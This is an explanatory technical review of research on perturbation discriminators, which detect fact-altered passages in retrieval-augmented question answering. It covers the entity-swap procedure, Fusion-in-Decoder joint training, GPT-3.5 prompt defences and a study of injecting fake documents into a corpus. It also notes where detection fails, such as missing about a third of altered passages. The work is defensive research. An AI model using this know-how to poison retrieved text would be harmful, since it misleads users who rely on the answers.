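# Perturbation discriminators: detecting altered passages in retrieved text before a language model answers

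## Retrieved passages, altered facts and what a discriminator does

A perturbation discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that someone has changed a fact in a passage of text. It is used in question-answering systems that retrieve passages before answering, where one altered passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Why So Gullible?*, and much other work addresses the same problem with different methods.

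Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the lookup design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever, the component that searches this collection, converts the question and each passage into separate vectors (long lists of numbers). It then returns the k passages whose vectors best match the question's, with k set to five or ten in training. A second model, the reader, receives the question and those passages and writes the answer.

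In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer is roughly

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the k retrieved passages. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question. The second measures how strongly the reader, given that passage, favours the answer. Neither factor measures whether the passage is true, so a passage that is on topic and wrong can carry as much weight as one that is on topic and right. Many later systems do without the sum and paste all the passages into a single prompt, but pasting adds no check on truth either.

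### Relevant but false

Hong and colleagues complain that most work on retrieval only sorts passages into relevant and irrelevant. Suppose the question is who proposed the heliocentric theory. A passage about the weather in Toruń is irrelevant, and a reader can learn to ignore it because it contains no candidate answer. A passage that wrongly credits the theory to Carl Sagan is relevant by any ordinary standard, because it is about the right subject and contains the right kind of answer, so a better relevance filter would still keep it.

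A counterfactual passage is relevant to the question but has been changed to support a false answer. It may look ordinary on its own. A conflict with the other passages or with something the model learned in training could reveal the change, as could traces that the alteration left in the wording.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is what the passages supply when the model is asked a question. One can test how much parametric knowledge a model has by giving it the question without the passages, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced as closed-book question answering. An answer given this way is a closed-book answer.

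When contextual knowledge contradicts parametric knowledge, there is a knowledge conflict. That was the definition in Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and the term has since grown wider. *MillStone* (2025) credits a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues with a division into three types, which *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses:

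- In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts parametric knowledge.
- In an inter-context conflict, passages contradict each other.
- In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to the same question in different words.

A counterfactual passage creates an inter-context conflict whenever an unaltered passage retrieved with it contains the right answer. It also creates a context-memory conflict if the model learned the right answer in training. Intra-memory conflicts involve no passages, so a discriminator does not address them.

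A retrieved passage can conflict with a model's knowledge even when nobody has falsified it. The world may have changed after training, leaving the passage right and the model out of date, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists such updated information as a common cause of conflict. This is a problem for any detector that relies on parametric knowledge, because a correct new fact and a planted falsehood can contradict that knowledge in exactly the same way.

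### The entity swap

Training a classifier requires many labeled passages, and naturally occurring false passages are not labeled, so researchers create their own. According to *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), most datasets of conflicting text are synthetic, made either by swapping entities or by having a language model write the contradictions.

The entity swap comes from Longpre and colleagues. In the form that Hong and colleagues adopted, it goes like this:

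1. Take a question with a known answer and run a named-entity recogniser over the answer. (This is software that marks names, dates and the like in text.) Keep the question only if its answer is a person, an organisation, a place, a date or a number.
2. Look for that answer in each passage that the retriever returned. A passage that contains it is "perturbable"; the others stay as they are.
3. Draw a replacement at random from the answers to other questions in the same dataset, with the condition that it has the same type. A person replaces a person, and a date replaces a date.
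4. Put the replacement wherever the answer stood in the passage.

One example uses the question of who created Victoria's Secret. In the retrieved passage, Roy Raymond and his wife, Gaye Raymond, found the company in San Francisco on June 12, 1977. The altered version replaces Roy Raymond with Patrick Denham but keeps Gaye Raymond's name, the city and the date. It also keeps a later sentence in which "Raymond" feels embarrassed about buying lingerie for his wife. Such mismatches are a known weakness of swapped text, because a classifier might learn to detect only them.

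Longpre and colleagues also tried swaps in which the replacement is of a different type from the original. In one, the United Nations replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. Such swaps are useful for testing whether a reader rejects nonsense, but they would be too easy as training material for a discriminator, so Hong and colleagues used only replacements of the same type.

Longpre and colleagues designed the swap to study readers that ignore their passages and recite what they memorised, not to imitate misinformation. Their opening example replaces Germany with Taiwan as the country on which the United States declared war in 1917. They count Taiwan as the correct answer, so a good reader follows the passage. Hong and colleagues kept the procedure but counted the original answer as correct, which rewards readers that resist the altered passage. Training a reader to follow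 whatever the passage contains will help on the first test and probably hurt on the second.

The swap produces passages labeled "altered" or "original" with almost no effort. "Original" means only that the experimenters left the passage unchanged, so an outdated Wikipedia paragraph would count as original even if it is no longer true. A discriminator trained on these labels therefore learns to detect alteration, and its value for detecting falsehood depends on how often altered passages are false and original ones are true.

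### Four uses of a verdict

The discriminator takes a question and a passage and estimates the probability that the passage has been altered. A diagram in the published version of *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows 0.2 for the passage on Copernicus, 0.8 for the one on Sagan and 0.9 for one that credits Leonardo da Vinci. Someone must then decide how to use these probabilities.

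The bluntest option is to drop every passage whose probability of being altered exceeds a threshold. A dropped passage cannot mislead the reader model. But if the discriminator wrongly flags a true passage, that passage is lost too, even though it may be the only one that contains the answer.

A softer option is to keep the passage and lower its weight. The discriminator (or some other judge) gives each passage a credibility score, a number for how far the system should trust it. In the formula of Lewis and colleagues, this score would naturally go next to p(passage | question), so that a passage counts for much only if it is both on topic and credible. An accurate passage that is wrongly given a low score then loses influence but is not removed. However, a false passage also keeps some influence, and the system needs a reader that can use weights.

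The verdict can also go into the prompt as plain text. Hong and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model they could access only through its public interface. Their prompt contains all the passages, an instruction to find and ignore any with wrong information, and then a line listing the numbers of the passages the discriminator flagged. The result then depends on how the reader uses that line, since it may follow a mistaken flag or be swayed by a passage that was correctly flagged. An instruction-only defence uses a similar prompt but no discriminator, so the reader has to produce the list itself.

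The remaining option is to train the reader and the discriminator together. The two share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into internal representations, and it is trained both to support good answers and to distinguish altered passages from original ones. This is meant to build signs of alteration into the representations the reader uses to compose its answer, so that the discriminator's verdict doesn't have to be passed to the reader separately. Pan and Kan (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, had already called for systems that combine question answering and misinformation detection in this way.

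The original system of Hong and colleagues used joint training for one reader and the written verdict for the other. It deleted no passages, though the word "detector" can suggest a filter, so their results are not evidence about what filtering would achieve.

### Scoring the detector and the answer

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A user asks who founded Victoria's Secret, and the retriever returns five passages.

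| Passage | Founder it gives | Altered? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roy Raymond | no | yes |
| 2 | Patrick Denham | yes | yes |
| 3 | another wrong name | yes | yes |
| 4 | none (store locations) | no | no |
| 5 | none (a fashion show) | no | no |

The perturbation rate is the share of retrieved passages that are altered, here two of five, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were altered, here two of three, or 67%. Recall is the share of altered passages that the discriminator flagged, here two of two, or 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered passages that the discriminator flagged, here one of three, or 33%.

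Even with a recall of 100%, a system that drops the passages it flags keeps only passages 4 and 5. Neither mentions a founder, so the reader must in effect answer closed-book. If the verdict were written into the prompt instead, the reader would still see passage 1, though it would be wrongly labeled as altered.

Hong and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, a single figure that combines the two (their harmonic mean). They do not report the false-positive rate, but one can recover it. With r for the perturbation rate,

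false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × r / (1 − r)

In the example this gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 33% again. The formula also shows that precision depends on how common altered passages are, as well as on the discriminator. If recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, precision falls as altered passages become rarer.

The standard measure of the answer, as opposed to the detector, is exact match (EM), which *SQuAD* (2016) defined as the percentage of predictions that exactly match any one of the accepted answers. The text is lightly normalised first. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) lowercases it and removes articles, punctuation and duplicate spaces. If the accepted answer is "Roy Raymond", then "roy raymond." counts as correct, but "Roy Raymond and his wife" does not unless the dataset also lists it.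 A wrong answer such as "Patrick Denham" scores zero, and so does "I don't know". EM can also stay low when detection is good, because the reader model may not use the detector's verdict or may lack the answer anyway.

### How much of the text is false?

A percentage of false text can refer to two quite different things, and the literature uses both.

Hong and colleagues altered passages after retrieval, so their perturbation rates describe what the reader receives. Their main test set has 1,830 questions with five passages each, 9,150 passages in all, of which about half contain an answer that the procedure can swap. They altered each of these with a probability of 30%, 50% or 75%. This made about 15%, 25% and 38% of all passages counterfactual, and they label the three settings 15%, 25% and 35%. These labels understate how severe the test is because they also count passages that never contained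 an answer. In the hardest setting, three quarters of the passages that used to contain the right answer now contain a wrong one. The rates are also averages over the pool, so the number of altered passages can vary by question, from none to every passage that had the correct answer.

The other share is the proportion of false text in the whole collection. For *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers generated one fake document for each of 1,500 questions and added it to a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages before retrieval. This added between 1,700 and 4,100 fake passages, depending on how the documents were written, or at most about 0.02% of the total. The readers, however, received only 10 or 100 passages per question. If one passage in ten is fake, the reader's perturbation rate is 10%, about 500 times the share in the collection.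 This may well happen, because the retriever looks for text that fits the question and the fake documents were written to fit it.

A tiny share of false text in the collection therefore offers little protection to someone whose question an attacker has targeted. When no one has targeted the question, the retrieved passages may well contain no false text, and in that case every flag from the discriminator is a false alarm.

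## A discriminator trained inside the question-answering model

Hong and colleagues' method, Discern and Answer, adds a discriminator to an existing reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), and trains the two together. What the discriminator can detect depends largely on how FiD reads its passages.

### How Fusion-in-Decoder reads

Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave introduced FiD in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. They built it on pretrained language models such as T5, which have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns input text into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, it uses attention to compute a weight for every encoder vector, and the vectors with the largest weights contribute most to the next token.

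FiD handles a question with several passages like this:

1. Join the question to each passage and its title, so that five passages give five separate inputs.
2. Run the encoder on each input alone. Nothing in passage 2 can affect the encoding of passage 1.
3. Put all the resulting vectors end to end in one long sequence.
4. Let the decoder attend over the whole sequence and write a single answer.

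*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) condenses this into one line, where E is the encoder, D the decoder and p₁ to pₙ are the passages with the question attached:

answer = D([E(p₁); …; E(pₙ)])

The encoder receives no information about a passage's rank in the search results, so shuffling the passages does not change the answer.

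The passages were encoded separately to reduce computation. An encoder compares every token of an input with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. With separate inputs, the work grows only in proportion to the number of passages. This let Izacard and Grave give the reader 100 passages at once, and going from 10 to 100 raised exact match (EM) by 3.5 points on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries.

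This design makes false passages harder to identify because the encoder processes passages one at a time. If four passages credit the heliocentric theory to Copernicus and one credits it to Sagan, the encoder cannot detect the disagreement, since only the decoder has access to all five at once.

### A classifier on top of the encoder

Hong and colleagues' discriminator is a single-layer neural network that processes one passage at a time, encoded together with its question.

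A single layer multiplies the numbers in the encoding by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The encoder's vectors contain 768 numbers each, so a layer that takes one vector as input needs fewer than 2,000 weights, compared with 220 million in the reader. Hong and colleagues argue that one layer is enough because the encoder has already extracted the necessary information. Nearly all the ability to detect alterations therefore has to be in the encoder, and training the discriminator mostly means retraining the encoder.

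Because the encoder and the classifier both work on one passage at a time, the discriminator cannot detect when one of five passages disagrees with the rest, which is probably the first thing a human reader would notice. It can still flag a passage because the content contradicts the model's parametric knowledge or because the swap left traces in the wording.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Hong and colleagues add up three losses with equal weight:

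L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

The first is the answer loss, which ordinary FiD training also uses:

L_qa = −log p(y | H)

Here y is the correct answer and H is the joined encodings of all the passages. The loss is 0.69 if the decoder gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability is only 0.05. The original answer still counts as correct when a passage has been altered, so the loss is high if the model follows the altered passage.

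The second is the binary cross-entropy loss, which trains the classifier:

L_bce = (1/M) × Σ BCE(p_m, t_m)

M is the number of passages, p_m is the estimated probability that passage m is altered, and t_m is 1 if it is altered and 0 if not. For a single passage, BCE is minus the logarithm of the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label. An altered passage with an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with an estimate of 0.2 adds 1.61.

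This loss has a known weakness when one label is much more common than the other. If 15% of passages are altered, a classifier that outputs 0.15 for every passage detects nothing, yet its average loss is only about 0.42. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues say the third loss, the contrastive one, is meant to stop the more common original passages from overwhelming the training.

L_contra = −log [ Σ exp(p) over altered passages / Σ exp(p) over all passages ]

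Both sums run over the passages of one question, and p is again the estimated probability of alteration. If two of five passages are altered and all five get the same estimate, the fraction is 2/5 and the loss is 0.92 regardless of the estimate, so a classifier gains nothing under this loss by outputting 0.15 for every passage. If the altered passages get 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss falls to 0.52.

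However, raising all the estimates for a question by the same amount multiplies both sums by the same factor, which leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. The loss therefore trains the classifier to rank altered passages above original ones, but does not determine how high an estimate must be to flag a passage. The cross-entropy loss does, so it makes sense to use both. The contrastive loss is also undefined for a question with no altered passages, since the upper sum is then empty. The swap cannot replace the answers to 27,916 of the 79,168 training questions, so any implementation has to skip the contrastive loss for those questions.

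### Why training the classifier could change the answer

FiD's decoder never receives the discriminator's verdict, so any effect on the answer has to come through the shared encoder.

During training, each loss adjusts all the parameters that contributed to it. The two classifier losses therefore adjust the encoder as well as the single layer, and the encoder's vectors change until altered and original passages differ in a way that layer can detect. The decoder computes its attention weights from the same vectors, so it can use this difference too. The answer loss pushes the decoder to do so, because attention on altered passages tends to produce wrong answers during training.

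The answer loss would push a plain FiD trained on altered passages in the same direction. But it would provide only one signal per question, based on the final answer, and the model would have to infer which passage caused an error. The classifier losses use a label for every passage, and this much more direct signal is the best reason to expect joint training to help.

The decoder does not have to use the new information, so Hong and colleagues checked by plotting the attention weights in its last layer as it starts to write the answer. In one example, the swap had replaced Gorsuch with Perez Hilton. Plain FiD attended to Perez Hilton, while the version with the discriminator attended to Gorsuch, which another passage still contained. In the other example, Blair Walsh had replaced Steven Weber. Plain FiD attended strongly to Blair Walsh, while the version with the discriminator attended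 to the two remaining mentions of Steven Weber.

Hong and colleagues describe these two hand-picked cases as a testament to the discriminator's effect, which is too strong. The cases can show that the mechanism sometimes works as intended, but not how often. Hong and colleagues could have measured the average share of attention that altered passages receive across the whole test set, with and without the discriminator, but they report no such figure. Even that measurement would leave some doubt, because a large attention weight shows where the decoder drew information from at one layer, not how much that information influenced the answer.

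### The experiment

Hong and colleagues used the T5-base version of FiD, with 220 million parameters. They trained it on Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages that Izacard and Grave's project had already retrieved. In training, the reader received 50 passages per question, half of what the original FiD used, because computing resources were limited. In testing, it received the top five, to make the comparison with GPT-3.5 fair, since GPT-3.5 could not take longer inputs. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how a current reader would perform.

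Hong and colleagues kept the 1,830 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test questions whose top five passages include at least one perturbable passage. This makes the test easier than usual, because the answer to every question appears in at least one of the five passages before any are altered. Their plain FiD scored 63.3 EM on these questions with five unaltered passages, whereas Izacard and Grave's base model scored 48.2 on the full set with 100 passages.

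The next table gives the test results at the three nominal perturbation rates.

| Perturbation rate | EM, plain FiD | EM, with discriminator | Gain | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 4.1 | 93.49 | 61.87 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 95.77 | 64.82 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 5.8 | 97.14 | 69.46 |

The gains correspond to about 75, 102 and 106 more correct answers out of 1,830. With this many questions, each EM score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so the luck of which questions ended up in the test is unlikely to explain them. (Hong and colleagues put the average gain at 3.9 points, because they also count the setting without altered passages, where the two versions are level.)

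The gains are small compared with the damage, though. At the 15% rate, altered passages lower plain FiD's score by 15.6 points, and the discriminator recovers 4.1 of them, about a quarter. At 35%, they lower it by 32.7 points, and the discriminator recovers 5.8, less than a fifth. The share recovered is smallest in the hardest setting, although the absolute gain is largest there, as Hong and colleagues emphasise.

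The discriminator may not be the cause of the smaller share, since its recall is highest in that setting. A question in this test has on average about 2.5 passages with the correct answer. At the 35% rate, the experimenters altered each of these with a probability of 75%. For a question with the average number of such passages, the chance that all were altered is 0.75 to the power of 2.5, or about 48%. The average over all questions must be at least that high, because questions with a single such passage raise it more than questions with four or five lower it. So roughly half of the questions had no passage left with the correct answer. Even if a discriminator identified every false passage, the reader would have to answer these questions closed-book, and this FiD scores only 14.7 without passages. The corresponding minimum is about 17% of questions at the 25% rate and 5% at the 15% rate.

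### What a recall of 65% leaves behind

With precision above 93%, the discriminator is nearly always right when it flags a passage, but its recall of 62 to 69% means that it misses about a third of the altered passages.

In the test at the 25% rate, 25.22% of passages were altered, or 2,522 in every 10,000. The discriminator catches 64.82% of these, about 1,635, and misses about 887. Its precision is 95.77%, so it also flags about 72 unaltered passages.

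So 887 of the 8,293 unflagged passages (10.7%) are altered.

That comparison includes the many passages that never contained an answer, so it is more revealing to count only those that did, about 5,067 in 10,000. After the swaps, 2,545 of these still support the correct answer and 2,522 support a wrong one. Among the unflagged passages, at least 2,473 support the correct answer and 887 support a wrong one, which raises the ratio from about one to one to nearly three to one. This considerably helps a reader that chooses the answer most of its passages support. It helps less if the 887 missed passages belong to questions whose passages no longer contain the correct answer, and Hong and colleagues give no breakdown by question.

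They also report precision and recall at only one classifier threshold. A lower threshold would flag more passages, which would raise recall and presumably reduce precision. With precision at 97%, there seems to be room to lower the threshold, but without results at other thresholds one cannot tell how much recall would rise. Changing the threshold would not affect FiD's answers, which depend on the shared encoder and not on which passages are flagged.

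### Which of the losses helps?

Hong and colleagues ran an ablation on a smaller development set of 256 questions, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributes. They used F1 to measure the quality of the flags.

| Losses used | EM at 15% | EM at 25% | EM at 35% | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 44.53 | 41.80 | 28.12 | 38.15 | – |
| Answer + cross-entropy | 49.22 | 43.75 | 35.94 | 42.97 | 77.30 |
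| Answer + contrastive | 45.70 | 44.92 | 37.11 | 42.58 | 68.47 |
| All three | 51.56 | 42.97 | 38.28 | 44.27 | 77.21 |

Adding either classifier loss alone improves performance by more than four points on average. The evidence for combining them is much weaker. Hong and colleagues write that adding the contrastive loss to cross-entropy greatly improves overall performance, but the average improvement is 1.3 points, or about three more correct answers on 256 questions. At the 25% rate, the combination performs worst of the three versions with a discriminator. The contrastive loss does not improve detection either, since the average F1 is the same with and without it.

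The row without cross-entropy has an F1 almost nine points lower than the row above, which is consistent with the contrastive loss not fixing the threshold. Its average EM is only 0.4 points lower, a difference of one question, so flag quality and answer quality are evidently not tightly linked in this system. This may be because the decoder benefits from a good ranking of the passages even when the flags are wrong.

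Another possible explanation is that a reader becomes more robust simply because it trains on altered passages and learns not to rely too heavily on any single passage. The ablation can rule this out only if the reader without a discriminator trained on the same altered passages with the answer loss alone. That is the natural reading of the table, but Hong and colleagues do not state it explicitly. If the plain reader trained only on unaltered passages, some of the gain in all of their FiD results would come from the training data rather than the discriminator.

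### Contradicted knowledge or clumsy text?

When this discriminator flags a passage, it must be relying on either parametric knowledge or the passage's wording. This matters in practice because a lie written by a competent person would not contain traces of the swap, so a discriminator that relies on those traces could miss it.

A classifier could detect some swaps from grammar alone, without knowing any facts about the subject. For example, one test question asks when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division. The original answer is 1995, and the randomly drawn replacement is "between 1652 and 1674", so the altered passage is about "the between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season".

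Other swaps read smoothly. A passage on Canada's geography names Middle Island, in Lake Erie, as the country's southernmost point, and the altered version replaces it with Mid Glamorgan. A reader needs some idea that Mid Glamorgan is in Wales to notice the error.

Hong and colleagues favour the explanation by knowledge, suggesting that training the discriminator improves the encoder's ability to "navigate its parametric knowledge space". But this reader's closed-book score of 14.7, or about one question in seven, suggests that it has little such knowledge, at least for these questions. The comparison is not quite fair, since rejecting a wrong answer is easier than producing the right one, and a model could place Mid Glamorgan in Wales without being able to name Canada's southernmost point. Even so, knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain a recall of 65%. When Hong and colleagues checked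 a sample by hand, 27.5% of swapped passages clashed with their own context, and a trained classifier may well pick up subtler traces of a swap than a human checker.

Their main evidence on this point is a transfer test. They took the discriminator and reader trained on Natural Questions and tested both, without further training, on 4,464 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset drawn from trivia and quiz-league websites. They chose these questions in the same way as before.

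| Perturbation rate | EM on TriviaQA, plain FiD | EM on TriviaQA, with discriminator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 54.4 | 58.9 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 49.4 | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 35% | 43.6 | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The gains are about as large as on Natural Questions, a good result for a system trained on a different set of questions. Detection worsened somewhat more. On development sets of 256 questions each, precision at the 15% rate was 93.6 on Natural Questions and 80.4 on TriviaQA. At the 35% rate, recall was 68.7 on Natural Questions and 58.9 on TriviaQA.

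Hong and colleagues conclude that the discriminator does not rely on shortcuts or memorisation. The transfer test is evidence against memorisation, because a model that had merely learned the particular questions and answers of Natural Questions would have no advantage on TriviaQA. But it provides little evidence about shortcuts. They altered the TriviaQA passages with the same procedure, again on text from Wikipedia, so any traces the swap leaves in one dataset would also appear in the other. A discriminator that had learned only to spot clumsy replacements would therefore pass this test too. Hong and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that swapped text may teach models such shortcuts. Testing whether the discriminator relies on them requires false passages produced in a different way.

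### Limits of the design

The discriminator learned only from the few types of answer that the entity swap can replace. Hong and colleagues left out 1,322 of the 3,610 questions (37%) in the Natural Questions test set, whose answers are of other types. People are by far the most common answer type among the remaining questions. The results therefore don't cover questions about causes, methods or definitions, or false passages that keep the names but change what happened, for example by adding a "not".

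Every FiD result comes from a single training run with one random seed and no search for better settings. A different seed usually gives a slightly different score, so without repeated runs it is unclear how much of a five-point gain would remain. The consistent gains on both test sets are reassuring. But the version with the discriminator also scored 1.1 points higher on TriviaQA when no passage was altered, which detecting alterations can hardly explain, so differences of about a point are probably best ignored.

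The most serious limit is that Hong and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each of the three perturbation rates, altering swappable passages with the same probability in training as in the test. Each model had therefore learned how common altered passages would be. A classifier's estimates depend on that frequency, since the same suspicious passage is more likely to be altered where alterations are common. Recall rose from 62% to 69% across the three settings, but this may be only because the models trained on more altered passages flagged passages more readily.

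Hong and colleagues defend the matched rates by arguing that one could sample the web to estimate how much of it is misleading. Yet in another appendix they justify testing several rates by saying that the real proportion is unknown, keeps changing and varies with the source. The second statement is more plausible, and it undermines the first. Someone who deploys such a system has to choose a training rate without knowing the right one, but the paper doesn't test mismatched rates, such as a model trained for 15% on passages altered at 35%.

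Joint training also requires access to the reader's parameters, which Hong and colleagues had for FiD but not for GPT-3.5.

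## The discriminator's verdict against an instruction in the prompt

With GPT-3.5, Hong and colleagues could change only the prompt. They compared an instruction-only defence with a prompt that contained the FiD discriminator's flags. They used the same test questions and perturbation rates as for FiD.

The experiment used text-davinci-003, a long-superseded GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI's July 2023 notice, *GPT-4 API general availability*, gave January 4, 2024 as the model's shutdown date, five months before the paper appeared at a conference. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date of the recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The experiment can therefore no longer be repeated through OpenAI's public interface, and its scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would find altered passages.

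### Four prompts

Every prompt starts with a worked example, a question with its answer, which gives the model a format to imitate. (Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from the prompt and its parameters stay the same.) In the printed version, the example asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The four prompts differ in what they add:

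- **Closed-book.** The prompt contains the example and the test question, without any passages.
- **Passages only.** The example and the test question each come with retrieved passages, and the model should answer from the passages and its own knowledge.
- **Instruction.** The prompt adds that some passages may contain wrong information and that the model should find and ignore them. The example has an extra line before its answer: "Passage 3, 5 are perturbed. Deriving the answer based on Passage 1, 2, 4." For the test question, GPT-3.5 has to write such a line itself and then answer.
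- **Discriminator's verdict.** This prompt is identical to the instruction prompt, except that the line for the test question is already filled in with the discriminator's flags.

Each token that GPT-3.5 writes depends on all the text before it, so if it first misidentifies the altered passages, that mistake can carry over into its answer. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch based on the heliocentric question, in which GPT-3.5 flags the passages on Copernicus and Leonardo da Vinci, keeps the one on Sagan and answers "Carl Sagan". When the discriminator flags the passages on Sagan and Leonardo instead, GPT-3.5 answers "Nicolaus Copernicus".

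They put the instruction after the passages because language models tend to give extra weight to text near the end of a prompt. But in the full layout in their appendix, the instruction follows the example's passages, and the test question's five passages come between it and the question GPT-3.5 has to answer. Repeating the instruction at the end might have helped a little.

The choice of example can change the answer, so Hong and colleagues ran each prompt five times, with a different example each time. They collected the ten most probable answers from each run, added up the probabilities for each answer and chose the one with the highest total. An answer that comes second in all five runs can therefore beat one that comes first in only a single run.

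### What each defence gained

The table gives EM on the 1,830 test questions.

| Prompt | No altered passages | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Passages only | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| Instruction | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Discriminator's verdict | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

At the 15% and 25% rates, the instruction adds 0.6 points, or about 12 correct answers. That could easily be luck, unless the model got only a few dozen questions right with one prompt and wrong with the other. At 35%, the instruction adds 2.6 points. On the development set of 256 questions, however, it lowered the score at every rate, by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.2 points, and by 1.6 points with no altered passages. Each loss is only three to six questions, which doesn't show that the instruction does harm, but the losses make it hard to claim that it helps.

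The discriminator's verdict raised the test set scores by 4.2, 3.8 and 4.4 points, or 71 to 81 more correct answers. It also raised every score on the development set. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence of greater robustness to false passages.

The verdict also adds 3.1 points when there are no altered passages to detect, which complicates that reading. From no altered passages to the 35% rate, the score falls 27.7 points with the verdict in the prompt, only slightly less than the 29.0 points it falls with passages alone. FiD, by contrast, gained from its discriminator only when some passages were altered.

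So part of GPT-3.5's gain probably comes from the format of the prompt. A line that lists the passages to use may make the model more likely to take its answer from them, or to give the kind of short answer that scores well on EM. One could check this by filling in the line with random passage numbers, or by always writing that no passage is altered, but Hong and colleagues report neither test. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on the development set the gain without altered passages was only 0.8 points, or two questions.

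Comparing the verdict with the instruction is cleaner because both prompts have the same format and differ only in the flags. The verdict scores 3.6, 3.2 and 1.8 points higher at the three rates. These differences are the best available estimate of how much the discriminator's better flags help this reader.

### When the passages do more harm than good

At the 35% rate, every prompt with passages does worse than the closed-book prompt. Even with the discriminator's verdict, GPT-3.5 scores 8.2 points lower than it does closed-book. FiD's score with passages never fell below its closed-book score, because that score was only 14.7. A reader that can answer many of the questions without retrieval can lose more points to false passages.

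A straight line between the scores at the 25% and 35% rates gives a rough estimate of where retrieval stops helping. With the passages-only prompt, this happens when about 26% of all passages are altered, and with the verdict, at about 30%. Only half of the passages in this test originally contained an answer, so these figures correspond to roughly 51% and 59% of those passages. Retrieval therefore helped GPT-3.5 as long as about half of the answers in its passages were right, and the discriminator changed that limit only slightly.

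The conference poster *Discern and Answer* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) advises relying on parametric knowledge alone when the passages are severely contaminated. This is sensible but hard to follow, since the person running the system doesn't know how contaminated the passages are. The discriminator could help. For example, a system could discard all the passages and answer closed-book whenever the discriminator flags every passage that contains an answer. Hong and colleagues did not test such a rule.

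At the 35% rate, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6 with the discriminator's verdict in the prompt, whereas a perfect defence could have raised its score to about 45. By the earlier estimate, roughly half of the questions have no passage left with the correct answer. The figure of 45 assumes that GPT-3.5 would score about 37 on those questions, as it does closed-book, and about 53 on the rest, as it does with unaltered passages.

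The paper attributes the poor result to the discriminator's limited recall, made worse by GPT-3.5's strong tendency to follow its prompt. Recall surely matters, because at the 35% rate the discriminator missed about 1,060 of the 3,471 altered passages, nearly as many as the 1,165 passages that still contained the correct answer.

But missed passages may not be the whole explanation. If GPT-3.5 had ignored every flagged passage, the remaining passages would have contained about as many right answers as wrong ones. The passages-only prompt has the same balance at the 25% rate, where it scored 37.8. The comparison is imperfect because the right answers are concentrated in fewer questions at the 35% rate. Still, the nine-point gap suggests that GPT-3.5 may sometimes have used passages it had been told to ignore. A strong tendency to follow the prompt doesn't explain this well, since the flags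 are in the prompt too.

### Flags that were little better than guesses

Hong and colleagues also scored the flags GPT-3.5 wrote when given the instruction. The false-positive rates in the last column come from applying the earlier formula to their figures.

| Perturbation rate | Passages actually altered | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.96% | 20.98% | 51.21% | 33.9% |
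| 25% | 25.22% | 32.32% | 50.98% | 36.0% |
| 35% | 37.93% | 43.42% | 50.54% | 40.2% |

Flagging each passage on a coin toss would catch half of the altered passages, a recall of 50%. Its precision would equal the share of passages that are altered, because the coin is as likely to flag an original passage as an altered one. GPT-3.5 had almost the same recall, and its precision was only 5 to 7 points higher. At the 15% alteration rate, nearly four out of five of its flags were wrong. The FiD discriminator's precision was above 93% at every rate.

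GPT-3.5's small advantage over the coin may not come from recognising alterations. All altered passages contain an answer to the question, whereas most unaltered ones do not, so a model gains precision simply by flagging passages that contain an answer. Flagging every such passage would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 30%, 50% and 75% at the three rates. Both measures would be higher than GPT-3.5's, but the flags would be useless for answering the question because they would mark right and wrong answers alike.

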